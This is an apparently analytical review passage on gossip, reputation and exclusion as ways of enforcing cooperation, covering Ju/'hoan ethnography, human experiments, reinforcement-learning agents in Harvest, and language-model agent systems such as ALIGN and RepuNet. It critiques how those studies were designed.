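Wiessner estimates that about a third of the complaints with no visible response still changed somebody's behaviour. If we add those to the cases of corrective action, criticism affected conduct in roughly a quarter of cases. Singh and Garfield (2022) read her evidence as showing that verbal sanctions were common but had limited effect. In their own study of the Mentawai in Indonesia, they found that formal penalties did more to repair cooperation between the two parties than to enforce norms.

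Ostracism was rare partly because people tried to prevent it. When someone left, the camp lost their knowledge, childcare and social ties, and might lose their close relatives too. Some people therefore stayed out of criticism they agreed with, so that the offender had enough support to remain in the camp. Criticism by three or more people included everybody present in only a third of cases. The experiments had no equivalent of this restraint, since half the votes were enough to exclude someone and none of the players were related.

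In one of the ostracism cases, which had little to do with free riding, a woman had relationships with several men from neighbouring Bantu-speaking groups. Ju/'hoan men saw this as a threat because such unions left them fewer possible wives. She left the area after repeated harsh criticism, and later died. According to Wiessner, the people who drove her out lost little, but a few close relatives who had hoped she could stay lost a good deal.

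Stinginess, greed and laziness made up only 14% of the issues that drew criticism. People who regularly produced little suffered in other ways, through low regard, fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. The record probably understates how often people avoided one another, because someone could quietly stop helping without it coming up in conversation. One observer recorded the conversations and did not choose them at random, and several could arise from the same offence.

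How well verbal punishment worked also depended on circumstances. A Peaceful Societies review of Wiessner's paper says she concluded that rapid social change and alcohol had weakened verbal punishment so much that it no longer controlled offenders, and that councils with government support might have to replace it. Homicides among the Ju/'hoansi rose sharply between 1993 and 2003.

### Small sums, few rounds and a helpful experimenter

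The experiments show that many people will report free riders truthfully when they gain nothing by lying, and will exclude free riders even at some cost to themselves. They also show that the threat of exclusion can keep contributions high for 10 or 15 rounds.

The stakes in these games were tiny. A free rider in Feinberg and colleagues' game could lose at most about 63 cents by sitting out a round, while a Ju/'hoan offender could lose access to food, relatives and land. Larger stakes would make exclusion more frightening, but they would also make cheating more tempting and the loss of a partner more serious. We can't tell from these games which effect would be stronger. The games were also too short to show whether outcasts form their own groups or whether members tire of reporting.

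The experimenters supplied much of what gossip and exclusion may need to work. They gave each participant an identity that lasted for the whole game and told everyone truthfully what their partners had contributed. In Feinberg and colleagues' game nobody met the same person twice, so targets of gossip could not take revenge and liars had little to gain. Results are less favourable in experiments that reward lying. These results therefore fit the view that gossip needs honest reporters and stable identities at least as well as they fit the view that it works without them. They provide little evidence about harmful norms, because groups nearly always rewarded conduct that was useful to them, although a few of Cinyabuguma and colleagues' participants voted against high contributors.

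Software also enforced every exclusion, so after a vote no member could secretly keep dealing with the outcast, and none had to be persuaded to take part. In a Ju/'hoan camp, exclusion worked only to the extent that each person was willing to stop sharing with the outcast, and relatives were often unwilling.

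## Do gossip and exclusion work among programmed and learning agents?

A designer can program agents to enforce norms or leave them to learn enforcement from rewards. Studies of programmed agents show what exclusion achieves when some agents are certain to practise it, while studies of learning agents show whether agents would adopt it at all. Exclusion reduced violations or supported cooperation in several programmed populations, though gossip sometimes added very little. In a recent experiment, learning agents that gossiped reached very high cooperation, but the experiment also rewarded them directly for having a good reputation.

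### Go-betweens that shut a violator out

Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2006) proposed in *Friends No More* that agents could gradually shut out a rule-breaker without voting on it. They developed the idea in *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (2009), taking inspiration from the firewalls that block unwanted traffic on computer networks.

Their agents form a fixed network, and each can contact only its neighbours directly. To find a partner further away, an agent asks a neighbour for the names of that agent's neighbours, then asks one of those, and so on. Suppose V reaches P through a go-between M, and then breaks the norm by sending P a forbidden file. Agents that enforce the norm can respond in four ways:

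- Avoiding: P refuses to deal with V again.
- Informing: P tells M what V did.
- Blocking: M gives V no more names.
- Protecting: M stops offering V as a partner to others.

Agents in this system gossip by informing. P reports V only to the go-betweens on the path, so agents off the path learn nothing. The go-betweens have already passed on an encrypted copy of the exchange and can check P's report against it, so nobody can accuse V over an exchange that never took place.

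If every agent only avoids known violators, a violator can cheat each of the others once, which still allows 99 violations in a population of 100. If every agent uses all four responses (avoiding, informing, blocking and protecting), each violation also closes the link through which the violator reached its victim, so a violator with ten neighbours can cheat at most ten times. For ten such violators, the limit falls from 990 violations to 100. Blocking and protecting lower the limit only if agents also inform, because a go-between can't act on an offence it hasn't heard about. These figures assume that violators enforce the norm too. If they let each other through instead, a violator can reach new victims through a neighbouring violator.

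Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues then ran more than 550,000 simulations in which only some agents enforced the norm. Enforcers and violators each made up between 10% and 50% of the agents, and violators broke the norm whenever they could. Any others were "meek" agents, which obeyed the norm but interacted with anyone and reported nothing. The table shows how each change affected the share of a violator's possible interactions that ended in a violation.

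| Change | Effect on the violation rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Raising the share of enforcers from 10% to 50% | −17.8 |
| Using another network instead of a tree | −12.7 to −13.4 |
| Protecting | −7.4 |
| Blocking | −3.1 |
| Informing | −0.3 |

Gossip had so little effect because it also helped violators. In half of the settings, violators avoided agents they knew to be enforcers, and an agent that reported an offence revealed itself as an enforcer to any violator on the path. Gossip cut the violation rate by 1.15 points in runs with fewer rounds than agents, because enforcers found violators quickly, but raised it by 0.4 points in runs with more rounds than agents. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest that enforcers should report only to agents they trust, or only early on. The average may understate the value of gossip because it includes runs in which enforcers neither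 blocked nor protected, where go-betweens could do little with the reports they heard.

The type of network mattered for a similar reason. In a tree, a few agents near the top are on a large share of the paths and hear most of the reports. Trees did best in the researchers' earlier experiments, where only enforcers used what they heard, but did worst once violators could use it too. The other three kinds of network differed from each other by less than one point.

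The 2006 paper had already reported that the mechanism substantially reduced the number of victims, but that complete ostracism was not always possible. This is because a violator is cut off only when all its neighbours block it, and meek neighbours never do. If half the agents are enforcers, scattered at random, a violator with ten neighbours has roughly a one in a thousand chance that all of them are enforcers. Complete exclusion can also harm bystanders. If the only path to some agents runs through the violator, blocking it cuts them off too, and the violator could threaten to split the network if anyone acts against it.

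These enforcers punish violations because they were programmed to, and the researchers did not address what would motivate a selfish agent to do the same. Their method also requires a norm that any agent can check, such as a limit on file size.

### Admission by all, by most or by one

Two later models let agents' behavior evolve. In *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014), 100 players repeatedly form random groups of about five candidates, who may then play a public goods game together. Each player has a public image score based on its contributions and a minimum score that it wants others to meet. After ten rounds, players copy the traits of those who earned more, with occasional random changes. Every simulation starts with only defectors.

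Cooperation became common when every member of the group had to accept a candidate, which meant the candidate had to satisfy the strictest member. It was about as common when the candidate had to meet the average of the members' standards, so unanimity was not necessary in this model. When one member's approval was enough, defectors got in and cooperation did not take hold. Cooperation never evolved when players could only choose whether to join and groups could not turn anyone away.

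Excluding a defector raised the other members' earnings at once. Suppose each contribution of 1 point grows to 1.85 points, which the members share equally. If four of five members contribute, each contributor gains a net 0.48 points. Without the fifth member, each gains 0.85. Excluding someone also leaves the excluders' own scores unchanged, unlike refusing to help a defector in the donation game. Cooperation still broke down occasionally, when random changes produced many defectors at once. Groups then excluded so many players that earnings fell until cooperators recovered.

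Nakamaru found a real case of unanimous admission on the Japanese island of Sado. An elderly woman there said that nobody could join her savings club unless all the members agreed. Members pay into a pool and take turns receiving it. Strict admission makes sense because a member who receives the pool early could then stop paying. However, the model assumes that everyone knows everyone's score, so it shows the value of exclusion when there is a shared record, not when agents rely on gossip.

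### More talk, or more experience?

Giardini and Vilone removed the shared record and had each agent keep private scores of the others. In most of their simulations, fixed members made up half of each group and filled the other half with agents they thought well of on average. After each public goods game, the agents gossiped, each speaking about 50 times and listening about 50 times. A listener averaged its own score for the agent under discussion with the score it heard.

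Cooperation survived in groups of 20 if each generation had two gossip periods, while groups of four needed five. With only one period, cooperation died out at every group size. That period came after the only game, so agents could not act on what they heard.

These results don't isolate the effect of gossip. Scores started at zero in every generation, so when a generation had only one game, agents had neither gossip nor first-hand experience to guide their choice of partners. Each additional period of gossip came with an additional game, and both gave agents more information. Agents in larger groups also saw more of the others. An agent belonged to two groups on average, so it saw about 38 others in each game when groups had 20 members, but only about six when they had four. This may be why larger groups needed less gossip. In Nakamaru and Yokoyama's model, where everyone knew all the scores,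 smaller groups generally did better.

A cleaner comparison kept the number of games the same but allowed gossip only between agents that thought well of each other. With this restriction, cooperation fell faster as fewer places in each group were filled by choice. So gossip did contribute to cooperation, including gossip from defectors, whose reports were as truthful as anyone else's in this model.

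Giardini and Vilone also simulated listeners who sometimes misheard gossip. In groups of four, cooperation survived even when listeners took almost half of all favourable reports as unfavourable. It suffered more when they took unfavourable reports as favourable, because defectors then found groups that would accept them, and it suffered most when both mistakes occurred. Giardini and Vilone conclude that a group wanting cooperation should treat an agent as a defector when in doubt. But they measured the share of cooperators in the population, which does not count what a wrongly excluded cooperator loses. The errors were also random, whereas a dishonest agent could choose whom to lie about.

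### Learning what a reputation is for

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with no rule telling it to protect its reputation or shun offenders. It has to learn from its rewards that other agents respond to what they hear, which it can do only if they do respond. In 2021, Nicolas Anastassacos and others studied this problem with agents that played the donation game with public reputation labels. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action by trial and error. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) reports that cooperation did not arise from scratch, and that the researchers had to include some agents with fixed strategies or give the learners an additional internal reward. This fits the theory, in which universal defection remains an equilibrium even with gossip.

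Lin and colleagues identify a further difficulty. Even when others respond to reputations, agents trained with most learning methods struggle to work out which earlier act led to a reward. A donor's gift changes what the recipient reports, the report changes how later donors treat the first donor, and that treatment affects still other reputations. The agents observe only the rewards that eventually arrive, and they often end up giving to everyone or to no one.

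As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose that the agent calculate the effect link by link, from its gift to its rating to what others later give it. Suppose that giving 0.1 more raises a donor's rating by 0.1, and that later donors give it 0.03 more in total as a result. With b = 5 and c = 1, the donor loses 0.1 points and gains 0.15, so it should give more. Under stern judging, the same gift to a recipient in bad standing would lower the donor's rating, so it should give less. The agent doesn't know the other agents' rules, so it models them from their public behaviour and uses these models to calculate the effects of its acts. It can calculate the effects of its own gossip in the same way, without being told in advance whether a high rating is praise or blame.

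A learner using this method entered an established population whose members followed simple standing or stern judging. It learned whom to help and how to rate others with only the donation game's payoffs as reward, and it reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. Four other learning methods ended up treating all partners alike wherever success required treating them differently.

This result shows that an agent can learn to live under a working reputation system without a bonus for its reputation. It does not explain how such a system forms, because the other agents already followed a sound norm when the learner joined. A population of learners would also have to agree on what counts as good conduct.

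LR2, published by Tianyu Ren and others in 2025, was one of the methods that failed in this test. It scales each agent's reward by its reputation, and agents learn how to judge others instead of following a fixed assessment rule. Lin and colleagues tested it in their own donation game, whereas LR2's agents usually occupy fixed neighbourhoods, so the failure shows a limit of the method but doesn't prove that it fails elsewhere. LR2's agents also don't share their assessments. COOPER, a 2026 system from Xinwei Song and others, lets agents exchange assessments and learn how much weight to give each neighbour's opinion. It uses two-player games and a fixed network of contacts.

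### Gossip as averaging

*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), a preprint by Yutong Wu and Arlei Silva, treats gossip among these systems most directly. (This is not the Wu who compared gossip with fines in human groups.) The agents learn how to act but follow fixed rules for judging others and passing on opinions.

Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent between −1 and 1, starting at 0. When it sees another agent behave well or badly, it records a signal s of +1 or −1 and updates its opinion to

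α × (old opinion) + (1 − α) × s

where α, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly opinions change. If α is 0.9, an agent that held an opinion of 0.5 and then sees a bad act lowers it to 0.35. An agent that sees nothing relevant keeps its old opinion.

Agents then gossip at every step. Each agent replaces its opinion with the average of its own and those of all other agents within a certain distance, called the broadcast radius. If the radius is zero, agents share nothing, and if it is unlimited, they all end the step with the same opinion. With a radius in between, an opinion can still spread through the whole population over time, as agents move and pass on averages that already include what others told them.

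The population's average opinion of an agent, smoothed over recent updates, becomes its reputation E. Wu then adds E to whatever the agent earns from the game, so

reward = earnings from the game + E

The theory of gossip has no such term. In the donation game, a good reputation is valuable only because it persuades others to help.

### A dilemma that the bonus removes

Wu's first test was a Prisoner's Dilemma with 15 agents. In each round, the agents sat at three random tables of five, and each chose one action to play against all four tablemates. An agent's score was the average of its four results. Two cooperators got 2 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator got 3 while the cooperator got nothing. A cooperator received a good mark from every tablemate. A defector received a bad mark from each tablemate that had cooperated and no mark from those that had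 also defected.

Agents trained without reputation learned to defect consistently, while those trained with it cooperated in about 95% of rounds. It made little difference whether gossip reached only nearby agents or the whole population. Wu suggests this is because agents see four others in every round and soon know most of the population firsthand, so they learn little more from gossip.

A simpler explanation is the reward itself. Suppose all the other agents cooperate and ignore reputations. An agent that always cooperates earns 2 points a round from the game and has a reputation near 1, for a total of about 3. An agent that always defects earns 3 points from the game but has a reputation near −1, for a total of about 2. Cooperation is therefore better even if no agent treats another differently because of what it has heard. Without any gossip, cooperation is still better if at least some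 of the others cooperate, and the two strategies tie if none do.

The bonus therefore removes most of the dilemma, and an agent that only maximises its reward should learn to cooperate. The published results for this game include no test of reputation without gossip, so they can't show that gossip contributed to the 95%. Wu also doesn't report whether agents cooperated less at tables with badly regarded partners. Agents that cooperated with everyone would have learned to earn the bonus without enforcing the norm.

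They also had no good way to enforce it. An agent at a table with one known defector and three cooperators could punish the defector only by defecting on all four, which would earn it three bad marks. Participants in Feinberg and colleagues' gossip-only game faced the same problem until the experimenters let them vote to exclude someone.

### Harvest, where agents can remove each other

In Wu's second test, agents could exclude one another by firing a beam that takes another agent out of play for a limited time. The test used Harvest, a simulated orchard in which agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they pick. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and stop growing back in an area where agents have picked them all. Each agent does best in the short run by picking everything within reach, but this leaves all of them with less in the long run.

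Agents can misuse this form of exclusion. According to Wu, Julien Pérolat and others (2017) found that ordinary learning agents first stripped the orchard and later learned to use the beam on one another. With fewer agents in play, the rest could live off the apples that grew back. Exclusion preserved the resource, but agents used it against competitors rather than in response to bad conduct.

Wu's version had ten agents, each of which saw five squares in every direction, and three rules for judging others:

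- An agent earns a bad mark for taking one of the last two apples in an observer's view, and a good mark for standing next to one and leaving it.
- When an observer sees no apples at all, it gives a bad mark to every agent in view.
- An agent earns a bad mark for firing the beam at an agent whose reputation is not negative.

Without reputation, average earnings peaked at about 67 apples per agent early in training and then fell to roughly 50. With reputation, they exceeded 110 at every broadcast radius. These figures include only apples, not the bonus. Agents with a reputation also fired the beam less and spread their picking more evenly over time.

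Harvest did include a test without gossip, in which agents relied on what they saw themselves. They too picked more than 110 apples on average, compared with about 50 without the reputation system. Most of the improvement therefore came with the reputation system as a whole and did not require gossip. Wider gossip further raised earnings, made agents more sustainable, and made the timing of their harvests much more consistent across the ten training runs.

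The bonus was very large compared with the reward from apples. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the agent received its reputation score as a reward at each step, so a constant reputation of just 0.11 added as much as all the apples an average agent picked. An agent with a constant reputation of 0.5 would gain 500 points from the bonus and only about 110 from apples.

Wu's test without gossip limited what agents knew about each other, but it still calculated rewards centrally from a shared record. The bonus was the average opinion of the whole population, which no agent could have known without communication. Observers also used this average to decide whether firing at someone was justified. An agent that fired at another it had seen stripping the orchard might therefore earn a bad mark, because most of the others had not seen the stripping.

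Gossip also changed the size of the bonus. Suppose one agent repeatedly sees another misbehave, and the other eight never do. Without gossip, the witness's opinion can fall to −1 while the other eight stay at 0, so the offender's reputation can't fall below −1/9, or about −0.11. With population-wide gossip, everyone adopts the average after each sighting, and the witness pulls it down again the next time, so the offender's reputation approaches −1. Wider gossip can therefore improve conduct by making the built-in penalty up to nine times larger, even if no agent uses the information to decide whom to exclude.

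### Wider gossip and less equal shares

Population-wide gossip produced the highest earnings and the most sustainable harvests, but also the least equal earnings. Equality here is one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when all agents earn the same. With no gossip, equality was about the same as without reputation. Gossip within five squares preserved that equality and kept most of the gains in sustainability, so Wu judged it the best balance.

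Wu suggests that when all agents share the same opinions, an agent with a bad reputation struggles to recover. Every other agent recognises it and has permission to fire at it, so it spends much of its time out of play. The rules make this plausible, because an agent's reputation changes only when another agent sees it do something relevant. An agent that is out of play can't do anything to improve its reputation, so it returns with the same bad one.

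As support, Wu points out that agents aimed the beam more accurately under population-wide gossip, with a larger share of shots hitting agents of negative reputation. But this measure would probably rise whether or not the targets deserved their reputations. Accuracy is judged by the population's average opinion of the target. Each agent sees others coloured according to its own opinion of them, and wide gossip makes that opinion match the average.

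Some agents may not have deserved to be targeted. Under the second rule, anyone who sees an agent at a bare patch gives it a bad mark, whether it stripped the patch or only walked past. Without gossip, that mark stays with the observer, but population-wide gossip lets it affect how all the others treat the agent.

Restraint could also explain the inequality. Wu cites work by Kevin McKee and others (2020) in which adding altruistic agents to Harvest raised total earnings but lowered equality, because the altruists left apples that selfish agents then ate. The agents with the fewest apples should have bad reputations and many time-outs if exclusion caused the inequality, but good reputations and few time-outs if restraint caused it. The published averages don't show which agents earned the least.

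Equality can also fall without any agent doing worse than before. Average earnings were above 110, so an agent with half the average would still pick more apples than a typical agent without reputation. But the index can stay high even when one agent is severely excluded. If nine agents pick 120 apples each and one picks 20, the average is 110 and equality is still about 0.92. A designer who wants to know whether gossip creates outcasts should therefore also look at the lowest earner and how it behaved.

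### How to separate gossip from the reward

Comparing the three broadcast radii in Harvest shows that gossip makes some difference, but not whether agents enforced the norm through what they told each other. An experiment could test this by varying the bonus and the information separately. All the conditions below would use the same game and learning method.

| Condition | Bonus for reputation | What agents know about others |
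|---|---|---|
| Bonus alone | Yes | Nothing |
| Own observation | No | What they saw themselves |
| Gossip | No | What they saw and what others told them |
| Scrambled gossip | No | The same number of reports, attached to the wrong agents |
| Gossip and bonus | Yes | What they saw and what others told them |

If agents with the bonus alone cooperated as much as those with gossip and the bonus, the bonus would be enough to explain the cooperation. The effect of gossip is the difference between the second and third conditions. Scrambling the gossip would test whether agents respond to the content of reports or merely to receiving them. In the two conditions with a bonus, the experimenters should calculate the bonus from a complete log of each agent's actions, so that gossip can't change its size.

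Whether agents can use gossip also depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they could act on it only if they had a way to refuse one group member without defecting on the rest.

Anastassacos's result suggests that agents without a bonus would probably fail to cooperate if they all started from scratch. That would show that they couldn't reach a cooperative equilibrium, but gossip might still sustain one that already existed. To test this, one could train agents with the bonus, then remove it and let them keep learning. If cooperation lasted with true reports but decayed with scrambled ones, gossip would be sustaining it. Experimenters could also replace one trained agent with a permanent defector. Agents that enforce a norm should begin to shun the defector, even if they have only heard about it, while agents that simply learned to cooperate would keep letting it exploit them.

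The same design could test learned assessment rules. Wu fixed the rules to study how opinions spread, and assumed that agents report their opinions truthfully. Agents that had to learn their own rules might enforce useful or arbitrary behavior, and an agent rewarded for apples would have a reason to damage a competitor's reputation with false reports.

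## Do language-model agents cooperate when they can talk about one another?

Wu's agents learned by trial and error how to behave in an orchard, and a built-in bonus led them to value a good reputation. Language-model agents start with more knowledge, since their training text is full of praise, complaints and advice about whom to trust. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, several models that never helped strangers helped them almost every time once recipients could post public messages about donors. Gossip added little in another set of experiments, where agents passed on opinions privately and could meet the same partners again.

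### Free riding can be the right answer

Without a way to hold each other to account, language-model agents often fail to cooperate in the same games as self-interested people. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* cites work by Piatti and others in which agents used up a shared resource, and work by Akata and others in which agents often defected permanently after a single betrayal. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Piedrahita and others report that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, become free riders in public goods games.

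Reasoning models may free-ride because they have worked out that contributing nothing maximizes their own score in these games, so the result need not mean that reasoning makes them antisocial. Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models cooperate when cooperation benefits them, and that gossip can make it beneficial. This could explain the free riding, but they did not repeat the public goods experiment, so they don't show that gossip would stop it in that game.

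Vallinder and Hughes (2024) found that cooperation could emerge among language-model agents in the donation game through cultural evolution, in which later agents build on the strategies of successful earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues object that those agents had centralised access to information about each other's interactions, and that the game had a fixed end, so self-interested agents should have refused to help. They add that the result depended on favourable starting conditions and that the study covered few models.

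### A public log and five tones of voice

Zhu and colleagues built a system called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), in which agents learn about each other only from their own dealings and from what others choose to write. Each agent has two modules, both run by a language model:

- The action module decides whether to help. It reads the agent's memory of its own past interactions and a public log of messages.
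- The gossip module takes over when the agent is the recipient. It sees what the donor did, picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of up to 150 words for the log.

Agents also write short reflections on how to do better, which they keep in memory.

ALIGN is decentralised in that no authority rates the agents. But every message reaches every agent and stays in the log permanently, and each agent keeps the same name. The log is therefore a kind of shared record, although it holds opinions rather than one agreed reputation for each agent. If ALIGN works, that is evidence for gossip combined with a public log and stable identities, and weaker evidence for word of mouth alone.

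In the main test, nine agents played the donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99. Their instructions described them as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. Each run had 36 meetings, enough for every pair to meet once, and the published scores imply that each agent was the donor only four times. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs each. The table shows how often donors helped, with the standard error over the five runs.

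| Model | Type | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% ± 0 | 0% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% ± 2 | 2% ± 1 |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% ± 16 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% ± 24 | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% ± 8 | 99% ± 1 | 96% ± 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% ± 2 | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% ± 3 | 54% ± 15 |
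| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% ± 3 | 60% ± 22 | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model, and for most of them the increase is far too large to be chance. Gemini's five runs averaged 60% cooperation with a standard error of 22 points, which is close to the largest possible for five runs with that average, so some runs must have come close to full cooperation and others close to none. We would expect this split in a game where universal help and universal refusal are both equilibria.

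The small spreads elsewhere are weaker evidence of reliability than they appear, because Zhu and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer each time. Repeating a run therefore mainly tests different pairings of agents. The zero spread for DeepSeek's reasoning mode shows that it behaved consistently under one set of instructions, but different wording might change the result.

### Do the agents respond to incentives?

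The last column of the table gives the results when Zhu and colleagues told agents that the game had exactly 36 rounds. The "endless" game also stopped after 36 rounds, so the two versions differed only in what the agents believed about the future. When told the game's length, the four reasoning models almost never helped, while GPT-4o Mini still helped almost every time. The reasoning models' results fit the argument that agents have no reason to help in a known last round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

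However, the version of the prompts used for the main results included an instruction to analyse games with a known end by "backward induction", which is the name for this argument. The test therefore shows that reasoning models can apply the argument when told to, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

A second test varied the discount factor γ. The threshold for cooperation, c/b, is 0.2 here, and Zhu and colleagues compared values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99:

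| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 80% ± 5 | 100% ± 0 |
| o4-mini | 1% ± 1 | 97% ± 1 | 98% ± 2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% ± 14 | 65% ± 22 | 73% ± 16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% ± 4 | 36% ± 21 | 69% ± 24 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% ± 0 | 100% ± 0 | 99% ± 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 27% ± 13 | 90% ± 9 | 94% ± 2 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24% ± 19 | 1% ± 1 | 94% ± 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% ± 25 | 62% ± 22 | 60% ± 22 |

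DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini followed the theory closely. In explaining one choice at γ = 0.5, DeepSeek put the value of cooperating at about 2 points, which matches the formula for always giving, (γb − c)/(1 − γ²). Kimi-K2 helped about half the time even when helping wouldn't raise its score. GPT-4o Mini helped at every value of γ when there was gossip, but in only 36% of cases without it. It seems to have responded to the prospect of being talked about, whether or not a good reputation would benefit it.

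Zhu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without its reasoning mode, which gives the cleanest evidence of how reasoning affects cooperation. At γ = 0.1, where cooperating didn't benefit the model, reasoning cut its cooperation from 27% to 0%. In a prisoner's dilemma with gossip and γ = 0.99, where cooperating did benefit it, reasoning raised cooperation from 68% to 100%.

This pattern did not hold in every game. Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market with six sellers and six buyers, in which a seller saves 1 point on each sale by supplying low quality. When buyers could post reviews, DeepSeek's reasoning mode supplied high quality 99% of the time, compared with 11% without reviews, and buyers chose the more expensive customised product 95% of the time instead of 8%. But o4-mini supplied high quality 82% of the time even without reviews, when it had nothing to gain. Without gossip,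 the same model had never helped anyone in the donation game. A model that follows its incentives in one game may therefore not do so in another.

Gossip did not always help. In an investment game, where one agent sends money that triples and the other decides how much to return, Kimi-K2 invested nothing with or without gossip. In the market, GPT-4o Mini agents earned about the same with reviews as without.

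### Less help for a constant defector

High cooperation doesn't prove that agents enforce a norm, since they might help everyone when they know others will hear about it. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a greedy agent that always refused to help and never posted a message. The others helped it less and less as it met more of them. No pair meets twice under the game's rules, so a donor could learn of the greedy agent's past refusals only from the log. This is the best evidence in the study that agents used what they read to decide whom to help.

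The agents also criticised defection. In one run with DeepSeek's reasoning mode, an agent named Luke posted that "Max's repeated defection" undermined trust, and explained privately that criticism would discourage further defection. In the donation game, reasoning models mostly criticised defection, while chat models mostly described it neutrally. The difference was small in the prisoner's dilemma, where 43% of reasoning models' messages about defectors had a negative tone, against 38% for chat models.

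The test was easier than it looks because it avoided a flaw in image scoring, where refusing to help a cheat looks like cheating. In ALIGN, recipients do the reporting, and the greedy agent never posted anything, so a donor that refused to help it got no bad report. If the greedy agent had truthfully reported each refusal, later donors would have had to read its record and conclude that the refusals were justified. Messages in ordinary language could explain this, but the experiment did not test whether agents would have excused the refusals.

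### One agreed signal can do most of the work

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one version, the instructions defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning. In the other, the digits had no agreed meaning. The table compares both with full messages, again at γ = 0.99.

| Model | Full messages | Digit with agreed meaning | Digit without agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
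| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% ± 0 | 100% ± 0 | 82% ± 2 |
| o4-mini | 98% ± 2 | 99% ± 1 | 20% ± 11 |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% ± 16 | 56% ± 3 | 3% ± 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% ± 24 | 36% ± 14 | 19% ± 8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% ± 1 | 100% ± 0 | 99% ± 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% ± 2 | 100% ± 0 | 87% ± 7 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% ± 3 | 81% ± 12 | 10% ± 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% ± 22 | 47% ± 20 | 26% ± 20 |

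Zhu and colleagues conclude that a digit can't fully replace natural language. But when the digit had an agreed meaning, four of the eight models did at least as well as with full messages. The other four did worse, though the runs varied enough that the differences could be due to chance. The evidence that agents need an agreed meaning is much stronger. Without one, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 99% to 20%, and one of its donors reasoned that signals nobody knew how to interpret could not enforce anything.

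The theory of the leading eight similarly assumes that everyone judges by the same rule. Agents that write in ordinary language get much of this agreement from their training, because it teaches them to treat "exploited" as a criticism. ALIGN's agents may have agreed even more readily because Zhu and colleagues built each population from a single model. Agents built on different models might read the same message differently, or disagree about whether a refusal deserves blame.

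### RepuNet: private opinions and broken ties

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*, proposed RepuNet, a system with no public log. Each agent keeps its own file on the agents it has met or heard about. An entry describes the other agent in words and gives it a score from −1 to 1. Each entry covers one role, since an agent that is reliable as an investor may be unreliable when handling other people's money. Agents also keep a "self-reputation", their idea of how others see them.

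After two agents meet, each revises its opinion of the other and of itself. An agent that is pleased or annoyed with its partner may then gossip to a third agent, which updates its opinion of that partner. Finally, agents decide whom to deal with again. An agent can form a tie only with someone it has met, so gossip can persuade it to cut a tie but not to create one. A language model makes all these decisions from written instructions, without a formula for combining opinions.

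RepuNet is therefore closer than ALIGN is to the theory of private assessment. Cutting a tie is also milder than a vote to expel an agent, because it binds only the agent that cuts it. In the investment game, half of the pairings were random, so even an agent with no ties would find some partners.

The experiments used 20 GPT-4o Mini agents, some prosocial and others self-interested. They played an investment game for 100 rounds. In another task, they repeatedly decided over 200 rounds whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, the later published version, added a prisoner's dilemma and reports the following cooperation rates, averaged over the last five rounds of five runs.

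| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% ± 4 | 85% ± 3 | 98% ± 2 |
| No gossip | 90% ± 4 | 81% ± 4 | 96% ± 1 |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 46% ± 21 | 29% ± 7 | 26% ± 34 |
| Neither | 9% ± 7 | 19% ± 6 | 17% ± 8 |

Keeping files on partners made a very large difference to cooperation, while gossip added only 2 to 4 points. (The paper's text puts cooperation without reputations below 20%, but its table gives the higher figures in the third row.) Gossip without files may have helped in the prisoner's dilemma, though results varied widely between runs.

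This result is consistent with ALIGN's. In ALIGN, agents never met the same partner twice, so first-hand experience could not help them choose whom to help. In RepuNet's investment game, an agent with 19 possible partners and 100 rounds would meet each of them about five times if pairings were random. By the last five rounds, it would know most of them first-hand and have little to learn from gossip. Gossip should be most useful early on, when agents are strangers, and averages from the end of a run can't show that.

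The published version also reports that cooperative agents formed clusters and isolated defectors, and illustrates this with networks from one of the five runs. Agents with better reputations cooperated more, but this correlation alone doesn't show that concern for reputation made them cooperate, because prosocial agents would cooperate anyway and earn good reputations for it. The comparison between versions is better evidence on this question.

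About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving task was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human gossip. The Ju/'hoansi, for example, criticised people far more often than they praised them. But most of the agents in this task were joining the programme by the end, so there was a lot to praise. The figure doesn't measure how often agents that refused to join were criticised.

### Does it matter that some agents started out generous?

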